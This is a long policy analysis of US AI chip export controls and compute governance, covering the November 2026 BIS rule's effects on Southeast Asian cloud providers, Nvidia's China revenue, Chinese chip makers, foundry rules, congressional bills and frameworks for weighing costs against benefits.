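BIS took an average of 38 days to process an export licence application in the 2023 fiscal year, but Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications were stuck in the agency's worst backlog in more than 30 years. The table uses 38 days as a good outcome and 180 days as a bad one.

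| | Malaysian provider | American hyperscaler |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A licence, which BIS may refuse or grant with conditions | None, if the supplier files its reports |
| Extra delay | 38 to 180 days | None |
| Income postponed | $7 million to $35 million | None |
| Finance | A lender may wait for the licence | It can pay from its other business |
| Next expansion | It may need another licence | More reports |

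Paperwork is a small part of this cost. Even if the Malaysian company paid lawyers $100,000 to prepare the application, a 38-day delay would postpone about $7 million in income. The company would recover some of that later, since chips that arrive later also wear out later. But rents for a given chip tend to fall as newer models appear, and customers who need computing power in March will not wait for a supplier that might have it in September.

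Uncertainty about whether chips will arrive may hurt a cloud provider more than the average delay. A bank can price a loan to a company whose chips will arrive 38 days late, but would find it much harder to lend against chips that may never arrive. Customers would find it similarly hard to sign a three-year contract with that company, while a hyperscaler can promise them a date.

*Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes the result of the US rules as a two-tier market, with strict licensing for local and other non-American operators and exemptions for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (The Nation Thailand, 2026) predicts a similar advantage for American cloud firms in Thailand.

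However, the exemption depends on nationality, not size, so a small American neocloud qualifies and Singtel, Singapore's largest telecoms company, does not. Providers elsewhere may gain too. A Japanese company can still install chips in Japan for Japanese customers without this licence, and some customers may move their work there. The hyperscalers are likely to gain most because they already have sites, staff and customers in the region, but the rule does not guarantee it.

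Local data centre landlords may do better than local cloud providers. Garcia Herrero estimates that operators who rent space to other companies own 84% of data centre capacity in Southeast Asia, and that users built the other 16% for themselves. Because the exemption covers chips for an American end user, a Malaysian landlord who loses a Chinese tenant could rent the building to Microsoft. Malaysia would keep the rent and the construction jobs, but an American company would take over the business of selling computing power.

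### The security case for the exemption

The remote-access loophole was large. Garcia Herrero cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented foreign capacity makes up 23% of China's computing power in 2026. About two-thirds of that overseas demand goes to Southeast Asia, which implies that the region supplies roughly 15% of China's total. The size of the loophole supports the limit on renting to Chinese-owned companies, but that limit applies to American providers too. It doesn't justify treating American and other providers differently when the customer isn't Chinese-owned, such as a Malaysian bank.

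The better argument for the exemption is that American companies are less likely to divert chips, meaning to move them to a forbidden user after a lawful sale. Prosecutors can seize the assets of a company based in the United States and seek prison terms for its executives, and the company has a large business at home to lose. A company that exists only to buy chips and run a few data centres abroad can close or change its name to avoid penalties. The monthly reports also give officials a record to check, and licensing every American purchase would take staff away from riskier cases.

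US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, of passing some to China. Megaspeed denies this. On 24 November, BIS added the company and six related businesses to its trade blacklist. One of them, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips in a Johor data centre on behalf of Alibaba, according to a New York Times report cited in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). Renting to Alibaba was legal at the time, so the arrangement shows why BIS wanted the new limit but does not prove smuggling. Malaysia's trade minister said on 18 November that he had not yet seen evidence of tenants re-exporting chips illegally.

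Where a company is headquartered also doesn't reliably show whether it is honest. Garekar reports that Singapore's investigation into false declarations about servers includes Super Micro, an American supplier that is also under scrutiny in the United States. The exemption covers a new American company with no security record, but not a Singaporean company with excellent security.

BIS could keep most of the security benefit and do less harm to competition by opening the exemption to any provider that passes the same audit, wherever it is based. The Diffusion Rule's national approval came close to this, but it came with caps and a security standard that suited American firms. Location checks could help by letting a local provider offer continuing evidence that its chips had not moved. Singapore's government seems to want something similar, as it said it was exploring how to secure "trusted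 access" for Singaporean companies.

### Early effects

Governments in the region have mostly promised to cooperate. Malaysia's trade minister told data centres to comply and said his government would ask Washington to clarify the rules on licences and on services to third parties, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysian officials have since told operators not to host or serve the blacklisted companies. BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter export rules against countries that tolerate evasion, so these governments would find it hard to refuse.

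American pressure may also lead other governments to watch data centres more closely. Four days before BIS announced its rule, Malaysia said it was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). Such a law could expose all of a data centre's customers to scrutiny by Malaysian officials, including customers with no connection to China.

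Companies and investors have reacted faster. A senior industry figure told Yicai that Nvidia had warned its partners, including Dell and Super Micro, of a temporary halt in server shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. If the halt applies to every buyer, the hyperscalers will temporarily lose their advantage. Yicai also reports that lenders delayed a loan extension for a company with a Malaysian data centre and many Chinese clients.

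Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left. He expects trouble for projects that depend on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026.

Very little of the evidence so far is a measurement, as the table shows.

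| Effect | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lower share prices | MN Holdings, a Malaysian company, fell by as much as 19% during trading on 17 November | Measured, but for one company on one day |
| Cheaper chip rental | Rents for Nvidia's B300 fell in November | Measured, but with an uncertain cause |
| Less lending | Bankers said they had stopped about half of Malaysian data centre financing deals | Reported by bankers before the rule came out |
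| Exposure to Chinese customers | 32% of capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, or at most 63% | Estimated from known owners and tenants |
| Fewer new data centres | Up to half of the capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen" | Predicted by one unnamed source |
| Larger market share for American providers | No figures yet | Predicted |

The share price is the day's low, not the closing price, and comes from EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026), which relays a Malaysian newspaper's report. The bankers spoke to Teoh (2026) for *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, published on 13 November, three days before BIS announced the rule. Lenders were already nervous about the Megaspeed investigation and about Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the day before over his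 relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Some lenders may also have expected a new rule, but nobody can separate that worry from their concern about the scandal.

The range for Chinese exposure is wide because no public record shows who rents what. Garcia Herrero's lower figure counts known owners and tenants, and the upper one assumes that every unknown tenant is Chinese. She puts Chinese exposure above 45% in both Malaysia and Thailand. Chinese-linked landlords look most exposed to the restrictions, because their main tenants now need licences and the landlords themselves cannot use the American exemption.

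Falling rental prices could help other customers for a time. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, quotes the head of Liquid Compute as saying that Asian data centres with spare capacity are "trying to broker it into the US". A start-up in Jakarta or Texas might therefore rent chips cheaply this winter. But if those providers then fail, or cannot get licences to replace their chips, the start-up may have fewer suppliers to choose from in two years.

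The best sign that hyperscalers have gained would be that they take over the space Chinese tenants leave. Garcia Herrero lists this among the signs to watch, along with Malaysia's server imports and the number of licences BIS grants. How long BIS takes to decide on local providers' applications would be just as useful. The exemption will be worth little if BIS approves most applications within a few weeks, but it could determine who wins the region's largest contracts if local providers wait half a year.

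Johnson notes that BIS issued the rule without asking for comments first. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advise companies to consider commenting on the limit of 12,000,000 TPP and on how BIS adds up linked sites. Data centres that were already above the limit must have their licences by 17 February, four weeks after comments close, so many will have to apply before they know whether BIS will change the rule.

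## How do compute controls affect competition among chip makers?

The November 2026 export rule also covers the companies that design chips, a business with even fewer strong competitors than cloud computing. Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the squares. Under American merger guidelines, a market with a total above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Nvidia alone contributes 6,400 based on its 80% share of sales, or 3,600 based on its 60% share of AI computing power. Google's and Amazon's own chips provide most of the remaining computing power.

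### Easier oversight, weaker competition

Compute rules are easier to enforce when the chip market is concentrated. The American ban on selling Blackwell chips to China mainly has to bind one seller, Nvidia. Nvidia can also make foreign neoclouds install its location software because they have few other suppliers. If there were fifty successful chip designers, BIS would have to track fifty product lines and find out who was buying each.

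Belfield and Hua (2022), in *Compute and Antitrust*, see the same features as a reason for competition authorities to step in. Officials can count chips and data centres more easily than they can value a company's data or talent. They can also transfer a data centre to a new owner, whereas transferred employees may quit. Belfield (2023), in a later version also titled *Compute and Antitrust*, gives the example of splitting a cloud provider into two companies with similar numbers of data centres.

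Neither version discusses how a break-up would affect safety oversight, but their argument conflicts with Sastry and colleagues' case for regulating a few suppliers. More suppliers would mean more companies to supervise, and a buyer with something to hide could look for the most careless one. But a government that relies on Nvidia to keep track of chips has a reason not to weaken Nvidia's market position, and every new duty is another requirement a challenger has to meet. *Can Antitrust Regulations Keep Up With AI?* similarly warns that safety and competition "can sometimes be at odds".

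Compute controls conflict less with competition among chip designers than with competition among manufacturers. Nearly all designers send their designs to TSMC, so officials could have ten competing designers and still deal with one main manufacturer. A second manufacturer as good as TSMC would ease shortages and lower prices, but it would also give smugglers another possible supplier. Belfield and Hua estimate that an advanced factory costs around $10 billion and takes several years to build, so this tradeoff won't arise soon.

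The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reported in 2025 that no competition authority had completed an enforcement case directly about the supply chain for AI infrastructure. It also described shareholdings that link the companies in that chain. Nvidia invested $18.6 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds in the quarter to April 2026, and some of that money went to AI developers that may use its chips. Nvidia has since agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

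Merger control has worked at least once. Nvidia gave up its attempt to buy Arm, a British company whose designs many chip makers license, after American, British and European authorities objected. According to Belfield, the European Commission worried that Arm's customers would stop sharing confidential plans with a company owned by their competitor. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* favors rules set in advance over lawsuits after the damage is done. One such rule would require chip makers to sell on equal terms to every buyer that passes the same security check, which would not reduce regulators' oversight.

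### Nvidia's sales in China

Nvidia and other opponents of export controls argue that the controls hand markets to foreign rivals. China is the obvious test case. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips there in October 2022, and Nvidia responded with slower chips that met the limits.

| Period | What Nvidia could sell | Revenue from China | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
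| Year to January 2022 | Everything | $7.1 billion | 26% |
| Year to January 2024 | Slower versions, until a second rule in October 2023 caught those too | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | The H20, which was slower still | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | The H20, but only with a licence from April 2025 | $19.7 billion | 9% |
| Quarter to April 2026 | The faster H200, in small numbers and with a licence | $4.6 billion | 6% |

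The figures for the three years after the controls began come from Nvidia's annual report, as reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*. They count a sale as Chinese if the customer has its headquarters in China or Hong Kong, wherever the chips went. The 2022 figure uses billing addresses instead, so it is only roughly comparable. Lenovo, for example, has its headquarters in Hong Kong, so chips that it builds into servers for a Texan company may count as Chinese revenue under the headquarters method. This may help explain how Nvidia reported $4.6 billion in Chinese revenue for a quarter when it shipped no Hopper chips, the family that includes the H20 and H200, to Chinese data centres.

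Sales to China more than tripled between the first and third rows because demand for AI chips was growing fast and the H20 was good enough to buy. The licence requirement of April 2025 did much more damage, leaving Nvidia with a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips and parts it could no longer use. By November 2025 it had earned only about $50 million from H20s sold under licences, according to Game Industry Library (2025), a site that summarises company filings.

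Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, estimated in 2025 that China could be worth $50 billion a year to the company. That is about 12% of the $424 billion that Nvidia will earn this financial year if it meets its latest forecast, which assumes no sales of computing chips to Chinese data centres. The true loss is probably smaller, because while chips are scarce, Nvidia can use the factory capacity it would have used for China to make chips for other customers, such as Microsoft. The loss would grow if the shortage ended.

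### Chinese chip makers

Chinese companies have filled part of the gap. Reuters reported figures from IDC, a market research firm, on 2025 shipments of AI accelerator cards in China.

| Supplier | Cards shipped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% |
| Alibaba | 265,000 | 7% |
| AMD | 160,000 | 4% |
| Baidu | 116,000 | 3% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% |
| Other Chinese makers | About 340,000 | 8% |

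Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share in China had fallen from 95% to zero. His figure covers advanced data centre chips, while IDC's also includes cheaper cards and sales from earlier in the year. Cambricon, a specialist AI chip company in Beijing, had revenue of 4.6 billion yuan (about $650 million) in the first nine months of 2025, roughly 25 times as much as in the same period of 2024.

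Chinese makers' chips are slower, so counting cards overstates their share of computing power. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former official who favours strict controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's total AI chip output that year would have about 5% of the computing power of Nvidia's. He expected the figure to fall to 2% by 2027 because Nvidia was improving faster.

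The source of Huawei's chips is also in some doubt. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, a quarter of what IDC says it shipped. A stockpile probably explains much of the gap. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that TSMC had made more than two million of the main pieces of silicon for Huawei's Ascend chips, on orders from companies that hid the real customer. Huawei cannot easily replace that stock, because other American controls keep the best chipmaking machines and the fast memory that AI chips need out of China. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the 910C, in 2026.

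The American chip ban gives Huawei customers, but the bans on equipment and memory limit how many it can serve. So far this has kept its AI chip sales mostly within China. A Malaysian deputy minister announced in May 2025 that the country would use 3,000 Huawei AI processors, but her office withdrew the statement within a day. Nobody has shown that Huawei has taken much business from Nvidia outside China.

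The longer-term risk of strengthening Chinese chip makers is harder to dismiss. A chip maker improves by selling chips, learning what goes wrong and spending the revenue on the next design. Chinese customers who would have bought Nvidia's chips are now funding that process at Huawei and Cambricon, and are rewriting their software to run on those companies' chips. If restricted chipmaking equipment gets past the controls or Chinese toolmakers catch up, the United States will face stronger competitors than if those customers had stayed with Nvidia.

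### Washington's part and Beijing's

China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up its first national chip investment fund in 2014, and a third in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Huawei launched its first Ascend chip for training in 2019. But Chinese companies mostly bought good American chips while they legally could, whatever their government preferred.

The best evidence for separating the two governments' effects comes from when Washington relaxed its controls. In July 2025 it agreed to let H20 sales resume, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's peak speed. If the American rules had been the only obstacle, Nvidia's sales should have recovered.

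By late 2025, Beijing was discouraging purchases of foreign AI chips. The Financial Times reported in September that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. In November, Reuters reported that state-funded data centres could use only Chinese AI chips, and that those less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips. Nvidia wrote in its filing for the quarter to April 2026 that it still did not know whether China would let in any H200s, a different Nvidia chip.

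By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, although the United States had approved up to 100,000 for each Chinese company, according to 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), a Chinese news report. Nvidia's finance chief said these sales made up less than 1% of data centre revenue, which implies less than $890 million for the quarter.

American terms account for some of the shortfall, because every H200 has to pass through the United States for inspection and incurs a 25% tariff on the way, which makes it more expensive. But the companies had permission to buy ten times what they got, so Chinese policy now looks like the tighter limit. The US government caused the sudden loss of H20 sales in April 2025, but sales then failed to recover mostly because of Chinese policy.

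Beijing's push for self-sufficiency is not fully independent of the American controls. A customer who has lost access to a supplier three times has good reason to find another, even without government orders, and the controls gave Beijing an argument for self-sufficiency that Chinese companies could no longer dismiss. Remarks from Washington also hurt. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. The Chinese regulator's backdoor allegations followed two weeks later. Nobody can say how much of Beijing's policy would exist without the controls, but judging by the investment funds, a milder version probably would.

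Nvidia also faces conflicting legal demands from the United States and China. Chinese antitrust officials have reached a preliminary finding that Nvidia broke the conditions they set when it bought Mellanox, a networking company, because it sold weaker products in China to comply with American export controls (Game Industry Library (2026) summarises the company's account). A fine on those grounds would be a direct cost of the controls, even though a Chinese agency would impose it.

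### Getting a chip made without approved status

Huawei's hidden orders at TSMC exposed a gap in the export rules. A factory could honestly believe it was making an ordinary chip for an ordinary customer. BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule applies to foundries, which manufacture other companies' designs, and to packaging companies, which turn bare silicon into finished chips.

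Under a US export rule, chip makers must now presume that any logic chip made with a fairly modern process is a controlled AI chip. According to the law firm WSGR, this covers the "16/14 nanometer" generation and anything newer, and chips presumed to be controlled need a licence for export to any country. Because the same processes also produce chips for phones, cars and cameras, the rule offered three ways to overcome the presumption, which ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes.

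| Who vouches for the chip | What they confirm | Can designers in the affected countries still use it? |
|---|---|---|
| A designer with approved or authorised status | The chip's performance is below the limits for AI chips | Yes |
| The foundry, if it also packages the chip | The chip has fewer than about 30 billion transistors | No |
| A packaging company on BIS's approved list | The same transistor limit | No |

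The November 2026 rule added the restrictions in the last column. Morrison Foerster notes that they depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. They affect Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil and the countries in three restricted groups, which include China and Russia.

Compute controls hurt small chip designers most. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in a South Korean trade newspaper, reports that the two routes the US closed mainly served small and medium-sized designers without approved status. BIS's original list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm.

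Suppose a start-up in Singapore designs a security-camera chip with 5 billion transistors. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion, so the two are easy to tell apart. Until November, the foundry could count the transistors, sign a statement and ship the chips. Now the start-up needs approved or authorised status, or its manufacturer needs an export licence. A rival in Taiwan with the same chip can still rely on the transistor count.

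The start-up also has little time. In April, BIS (2026) moved the deadline for approval applications to 31 December 2026, six weeks after the new rule took effect. Applicants may count as authorised for 180 days after that date. A company that misses the deadline, or waits longer than 180 days for an answer, could find no foundry willing to take its order, because a foundry risks heavy penalties for a mistake and earns little from a small customer.

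A Chinese company could set up a shell company in Southeast Asia, divide an AI chip into several pieces, each below the transistor limit, and have them made in South Korea or Taiwan. According to 이, the restriction aims to stop this practice. But the transistor count is a crude test of what a chip is for, and a dishonest designer can plan around it.

But BIS could have prevented much of this by setting a lower limit of 10 billion transistors for designers in the five added countries. That limit would have let the camera chip through while making an AI chip three times as hard to divide. Faster approval for companies with known owners would also help. Without such changes, some designers will probably move their headquarters, and others may take their orders to Chinese foundries. South Korean companies could lose too, since Samsung and five others are among the 24 packaging companies on the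 approved list.

### Priority for American buyers

Congress has considered two bills that would change who gets Nvidia's chips. The GAIN AI Act, from senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, would require chip makers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under an arms embargo. The Senate included it in its defence bill for 2026.

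The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft publicly backed the GAIN AI Act and that Amazon had told Senate staff it did too. Both companies buy enormous numbers of Nvidia chips and compete with Alibaba and Tencent in cloud computing, so they stood to get chips sooner and face weaker rivals. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales and bargaining power, called the shortage "a problem that does not exist" and said it never deprived American customers to serve others.

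The bill's right to buy first mostly helps buyers who can pay at once, which favours the hyperscalers over the start-ups and universities that supporters often said could not get chips. At present it would help hardly anyone, because Chinese customers' H200s bring in less than 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue, and diverting all of them to Americans would increase supply by about that much. The bill would matter more if China opened its market. If ten Chinese companies each bought their full 100,000 H200s, they would take a million chips, equivalent to about a fifteenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

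Negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act from the final defence bill in December 2025, after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. It is not among the three chip bills in the 2027 package either, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January. BIS used part of the idea when it made H200 sales to China possible in January 2026. It required exporters to certify that American customers had enough supply, and capped shipments to China at half the volume sold in the United States.

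The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say in individual chip exports. The government would have to tell Congress before licensing advanced chips for China and similar countries, and Congress would have 30 days to pass a resolution against the sale, as it can with weapons. The bill would also let trusted American companies send chips to their own data centres in friendlier countries without a licence. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote the bill, and the committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026.

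Nvidia again stood to lose sales. American cloud companies would gain from the exemption, and AI developers would gain because their Chinese rivals would lack chips. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, opposed the bill, which would take power from the president. Many Republicans who had disliked the H200 decision supported the bill.

The AI Overwatch Act may block fewer chip sales than its supporters or opponents expect, because the president can veto a resolution against a sale and Congress has never stopped a weapons sale this way. The Act would more reliably delay sales and give politicians details, through each notice, of who was buying which chips. An extra month of uncertainty on every order would burden a chip maker even if Congress didn't object. The Act is now in the same 2027 defence bill as the Chip Security Act, and negotiators may have softened it.

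### The price of required security features

A new chip maker might also have to build in whatever security features the Chip Security Act eventually requires. Most of the cost is in design and testing, so it hardly depends on how many chips the company sells. Suppose a location and attestation system costs $30 million to develop and certify. Nvidia reported operating expenses of $9.2 billion for the quarter to October 2026, or about $30 million every seven hours. For a start-up that sells 20,000 chips a year at $10,000 each, $30 million is 15% of annual revenue.

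For a chip start-up, the delay caused by compute controls could do more harm than the cost of complying with them. Changing the hardware late in a chip's design can postpone the chip by months, and a start-up with one product has nothing else to sell in the meantime. Requirements that software can meet, such as responding to a timing server, burden new companies much less than those that need new circuits.

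Open standards would remove part of this cost, because a start-up could copy an open security design such as Caliptra instead of inventing its own. It would still have to fit the design into its chip and prove that the result was secure. Regulators could reduce that expense by certifying the shared part once and letting every company that uses it unchanged rely on the certificate. Payment card makers already do something similar when they build on a chip that a laboratory has tested.

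Since 2021, Microsoft has required a security component called a TPM in computers that run Windows 11. The requirement did not give one supplier control of the market, because an industry group publishes the standard, several companies make the part, and Intel and AMD include it in their processors. This is an encouraging precedent for compute controls, although the requirement left many owners of older computers unable to upgrade.

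Belfield and Hua warn that a badly structured agreement between chip makers on hardware security could shut out new entrants. The established companies might standardize features that their chips already have, keep the patents, or set fees that only they can afford. Governments can prevent most of this by requiring free licences and open membership before they make a standard compulsory. Even then, if every chip used the same security design, one flaw could expose them all.

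## How have these costs been weighed against the benefits?

A compute rule imposes costs as soon as companies have to obey it, but its main benefit is avoiding a disaster that might never have happened. Few people have tried to estimate both in dollars. Researchers more often ask whether a rule could offer the same protection with less harm.

### Five safeguards

Sastry and colleagues propose five safeguards for any government that regulates through compute. One is to exclude small-scale AI computing and chips not meant for AI. In early 2024 they calculated that renting the computing power to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP would cost at least $100 million, which only large companies could afford. This exclusion may not remain workable, because someone might one day train a dangerous model on thousands of linked gaming chips. Governments might then have to rely more on other kinds of regulation.

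Another safeguard is to use methods that protect privacy, ideally by giving the regulator only a yes-or-no answer. There is a precedent in nuclear arms control, where engineers have designed equipment that lets an inspector confirm that a warhead meets the terms of an agreement without learning how the warhead works.

Sastry and colleagues would also reserve compute controls for harms that governments have to prevent in advance. Governments often prefer to let people act freely and then fine or tax those who cause harm. That approach fails when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for. A company worth $10 billion that caused a loss of $1 trillion could pay for only 1% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to be careful.

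The other two safeguards are about how regulators behave. Regulators should review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year, and be as ready to loosen them as to tighten them. The law should also limit what regulators can demand and from whom, and provide checks such as public comment, court review, whistleblower protections and a consumer advocate inside the agency.

The table rates three American rules against these tests. The ratings are judgements, and the final text of the Chip Security Act may differ from the June 2026 version used here.

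| Safeguard | Identity checks proposed in 2024 | Chip Security Act | BIS rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out small-scale and non-AI computing | Fails. The checks cover even the smallest rented server | Mostly passes. It covers only AI data centre chips abroad, but has no minimum number | Partly passes. Providers can rent about 758 H100s to Chinese-owned companies without a licence, but the licence rule for five countries has no similar allowance |
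| Protect privacy | Mostly fails. Providers keep names, addresses and connection records for at least two years | Partly passes. A yes or no for each chip could be enough, but officials may also record its location and user | Mostly fails. It relies on ownership checks and licence applications |
| Act in advance only where necessary | Partly passes. The case is stronger for dangerous AI models than for ordinary hacking | Passes. A fine does not bring back a smuggled chip | Passes for Chinese military uses, but the case is weaker for chips that serve a Malaysian bank |
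| Review regularly | Partly passes. Bans on accounts expire after a year unless renewed, but the checks have no end date | Mostly passes. Reviews start after two years and continue annually for three more | Mostly fails. Comments may lead to changes, but BIS has announced no regular reviews |
| Add legal and procedural protections | Mostly passes. BIS asked for comments first, estimated the cost and planned redress for rejected customers | Partly passes. It requires public consultation and reports to Congress, but limits court review | Mostly fails. It took effect before the public could comment |

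The identity checks had the worst scope but the best procedure, which let companies point out the conflict with the Stored Communications Act before anyone had handed over a customer's records.

The Chip Security Act does the best job overall of weighing costs against benefits, partly because lawmakers slowed it down. Huizenga's amendment gives the Commerce Department more time to study the options than the original bill allowed for requiring location checks, and it requires the department to recommend cost-effective mechanisms. Later reviews must also estimate how much a smuggler would have to spend to defeat each mechanism at scale. That estimate could be very useful, because a check that costs $50 million to install is a poor investment if smugglers can evade it for $50,000.

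The amendment also lets Commerce waive the requirements, but only if it finds that they unduly burden American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers have not solved the problem of foreign chips that escape the rules. It must then send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days before the waiver. Commerce does not have to provide a similar analysis showing that the benefits of the checks exceed their costs.

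None of the five safeguards directly protects competition. A rule could satisfy all of them and still favour the largest companies, for example by accepting their own statements about their chips while sending inspectors to everyone else. BIS's exemption for American companies in Southeast Asia would score no worse against these safeguards than an exemption open to any company that passed an audit, although the second would harm local providers much less. A sixth safeguard could require regulators to treat companies alike if they pose the same risk.

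### Targeted oversight or strict limits

Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the paper that proposed the safeguards, and various colleagues have argued for focusing oversight on the frontier. Their best argument is that a high threshold removes most of the burden and keeps much of the benefit. BIS's identity checks could have covered 1.8 million new accounts a year, while a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have covered at most a few hundred customers. If the greatest danger comes from the most advanced models, checking the other accounts adds very little protection against it.

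Critics reply that the threshold will not stay high. Sastry and colleagues anticipate the objection that a threshold that exempts nearly everyone today could cover much of the industry as companies use more compute. Regular reviews of the threshold can prevent this, but only if regulators are willing to give up authority over companies they already supervise.

A high threshold also misses dangerous models that need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, and a future model of that size might help someone design a pathogen. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and a single chip. Sastry and colleagues accept that such cases need other policies, so targeted oversight does less harm to privacy and competition partly because it covers fewer risks.

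People who fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction often want to go much further. Scher and Thiergart point out that if governments banned large training runs, a cheat would probably avoid using one enormous data centre and might instead divide the work among several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Scher and Thiergart think this is possible without new technology if governments let inspectors count the chips and install cameras. Interviewing staff and rewarding whistleblowers could also help.

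The treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has even lower limits. It would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, one-hundredth of California's threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, a run at that limit costs about $1.9 million. The ban would have stopped Apertus, the Swiss universities' model, which used about six times the permitted compute.

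A cluster of sixteen H100s would need more than six years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so one small cluster doesn't threaten the ban. Small clusters would be monitored because someone could combine hundreds of them to evade it. Owners who aren't evading the ban would have to accept monitoring too, and most of them would be universities, hospitals and ordinary companies.

Supporters of strict limits argue that the harm to privacy and competition is tiny compared with human extinction, which humanity could not correct afterwards. This reasoning would justify almost any rule with some chance of helping, so it cannot show whether a limit of 16 chips is better than one of 1,000. To justify the lower limit, supporters need evidence that it would catch cheats whom the higher one would miss, and that enough governments would accept it. A treaty that drives away one major power could still do most of the harm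 to privacy and competition while providing little protection.

Scher and Thiergart's case for monitoring small data centres applies to a treaty between rivals who expect each other to cheat, and is much weaker for a national law on safety testing. They assume that governments already have the political will for an agreement, and note that governments might not need one if the United States kept its lead through strong export controls and very good security for model weights. The US government could then control frontier development with domestic law, at least for a while.

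### Government power and corporate power

Some people, including the policy analyst Adam Thierer, oppose compute rules because they think the rules threaten innovation or liberty. Sastry and colleagues take their point about computing without permission from Thierer. They also cite the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who warned in 2023 that restricting powerful models to a few organisations would give those organisations a dangerous advantage over everyone else.

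This side has a good point about invisible costs. An official can estimate how many minutes it takes to check a customer's documents, but nobody can count the companies that were never founded because their founders could not get chips. Kembery adds that officials know so little about future AI that they could easily overregulate based on a bad guess, which could itself concentrate power.

The benefits of a fixed threshold may also fade while its privacy and competition costs continue. Kembery cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, a model that costs $190 million to train today would cost $190,000 in 2031, and few regulators could keep track of everyone able to spend that much.

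Defenders reply that the most advanced models will still need huge amounts of compute, so a threshold that rises with technology can keep covering them. They also argue that the delay before everyone else catches up is valuable if governments use it to prepare, for instance by improving defences against cyberattacks and new diseases, and that a rule for $100 million training runs leaves nearly all inventors as free as before. This is a good defence of frontier thresholds, but it does little to justify identity checks on every server or a limit of 16 chips.

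Others worry less about the state than about the companies that already control AI compute. Five companies own most of it, and one designs most of the chips. A government that relies on them to supervise customers, or exempts them from licences, gives them more power over their rivals. Sastry and colleagues had seen no sign of cloud providers using their position for political ends, but acknowledge that providers could, much as social media companies can decide what people say on their platforms. Critics who worry most about these companies want governments to deal with their power first, by splitting them up or making them serve all customers on equal terms.

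But an Amazon made smaller by antitrust action could still rent chips to a reckless developer, and competing laboratories could still race to release a dangerous model. Antitrust cases also take years. The concern about corporate power is more persuasive as an argument about how governments should write compute rules than as an argument against having them. It weighs heavily against the exemption for American cloud companies, and it favours a chip registry if competition authorities can also use the registry to see who is accumulating chips.

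The two groups of critics fear different kinds of concentration, so addressing one concern can worsen the other. If the government does the monitoring itself, cloud companies learn less about their competitors, but officials learn more about everyone they monitor. Dividing the work can help. For example, a cloud provider could see how many chips a customer uses and an independent auditor could see what the customer does with them, while the government hears only about violations.

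### A hypothetical break-even calculation

Economists have a way to compare a known cost with an uncertain benefit. They work out how effective a rule would have to be to pay for itself, and then ask whether that is believable. The formula is:

reduction needed in yearly probability = yearly cost ÷ size of the loss

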